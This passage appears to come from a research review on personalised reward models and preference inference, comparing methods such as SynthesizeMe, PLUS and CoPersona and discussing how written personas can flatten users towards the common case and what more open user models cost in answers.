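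When Llama 3.3 70B judged responses with no information about the user, its accuracy was 56.7 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 54.4 per cent on PRISM. SynthesizeMe raised these figures to 62.0 and 57.0 per cent. The example choices alone did at least as well, with 62.0 and 57.8 per cent, while the persona alone lowered accuracy slightly, to 53.7 and 53.8 per cent. Personas were more useful with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where the persona alone raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7 to 57.4 per cent.

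As with VPL, data from everyone helped more than information about the individual. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on everyone's choices scored 71.5 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 63.5 on PRISM. Adding personas raised both scores by less than a point, a gain that Ryan and colleagues say is within the margin of error.

### How open a description really is

A description can express a preference that no one in the training data had, but the reward model must also change its scores in response. Nam and colleagues tested this by training the summariser but not the reward model. Accuracy on UltraFeedback-P was between 42 and 54 per cent, about what guessing would give. Summaries written by GPT-4o did not solve the problem either. With two user types, a trained 3-billion-parameter reward model using those summaries scored 59.3 per cent, while PLUS scored 69.4 per cent with a smaller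 reward model.

The new-animals test was favourable to PLUS because the reward model had learned to prefer the response about whichever animal the summary mentioned, and that rule works for rabbits as well as for cats. It would not work for a user who wanted jokes, whatever the animal. The summary could include this preference, but nothing in the training data would have taught the reward model to score funny responses higher. A larger language model might already be able to do this, which is a reason to expect better results as the underlying models improve.

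The summariser also has to produce the right description. If a user has asked only about recipes, "prefers short answers" would explain the record perfectly, and the summariser would have no reason to mention medicines. *CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem facet coverage bias. A person's history may contain a lot of evidence about one aspect of their preferences and none about another, and personalisation methods tend to apply the well-documented aspect everywhere.

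CoPersona decides which aspects of users to describe by grouping users by their histories and asking a language model what distinguishes the groups. It then labels each part of a user's description by how much evidence supports it, and fills the gaps from people who are similar in other ways. Choosing aspects and filling gaps this way both bring the population prior back. An aspect on which only a few people differ may never appear in the list, and if someone has an unusual combination of tastes, the missing part of their description is filled in from people with the usual combination.

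Language models' own priors affect such guesses, as they did when the models estimated how much travellers would pay to save time. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether OpenAI models could infer preferences that users had revealed only indirectly in earlier conversations. The GPT-5 models, then new, were right 40 to 55 per cent of the time. Across all the models tested, accuracy was lower for preferences that went against stereotypes, which suggests that the models relied on their priors about similar people.

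### Do personas drift towards the common case?

Some evidence suggests that written personas make people look more alike than they are. Ryan and colleagues compared SynthesizeMe's personas with what PRISM users had said they wanted from an AI. GPT-4o mini judged that 56 per cent of the personas from the 70-billion-parameter model matched the right person, but also that 46 to 47 per cent matched a random other person. Many of the descriptions were therefore general enough to fit almost anyone. People's stated wishes may also be similar, which would raise both figures.

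Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, 2026) gave language models increasingly detailed personas and measured how far apart the models' internal representations of them were. In one 72-billion-parameter model, the average distance between personas fell from 14.4 when they specified only age and gender to below 6 when they were most detailed. In tests of moral judgement and taste in websites, personas representing groups of people who disagreed strongly with each other did not show the same strong disagreement.

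More detail also made predictions worse. In a set of marketing tasks, personas with only age and gender averaged 61.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 52.7 for detailed customer profiles written by a language model and 50.7 for profiles written by experts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues built their personas from lists of attributes, whereas PLUS and SynthesizeMe start from a person's choices and keep what helps to predict them, which should protect against some of this flattening. Neither PLUS nor SynthesizeMe reports accuracy separately for people with rare preferences, so the amount of protection is unclear.

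### What openness costs

The assistant needs more answers when the set of possible users is more open, but how many more depends on how the designers divide the prior. Suppose a user makes short choices in four of five questions about recipes. With only types A and B, the assistant predicts a short choice about medicines with 79 per cent probability. If it dropped the types and learned each topic separately, starting with every rate equally likely, its prediction for medicines would be 50 per cent. An ordinary type A user would then have to answer questions on every topic.

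A compromise is to keep both types and reserve 10 per cent of the prior for users whose preferred length depends on the topic. The prediction for medicines is then 77 per cent, which is only slightly worse for the ordinary user. For the user with the recipes and medicines, the probability that preferred length depends on the topic reaches 95 per cent after 20 answers.

If the designers don't know that topic matters, they could divide the same 10 per cent among 100 features, such as topic, time of day and the length of the question. After 20 answers, the probability of the right feature is only about 14 per cent, assuming that none of the others happens to match the user's choices. After 40 answers in the same proportions, it is 98 per cent. Considering a hundred times as many possible explanations therefore requires perhaps 20 more answers from this user. That is a small burden for someone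 who uses an assistant every day, but CAPE's five questions would be too few.

Users can avoid most of this effort by saying what they want. PLUS can learn from ordinary conversation, with an accuracy of 68.3 per cent on the two-type data, compared with 69.4 per cent from labelled choices. Nam and colleagues add that people can read and edit a summary, unlike a vector. A sentence about recipes and medicines could replace 40 choices if the reward model had learned to use such sentences.
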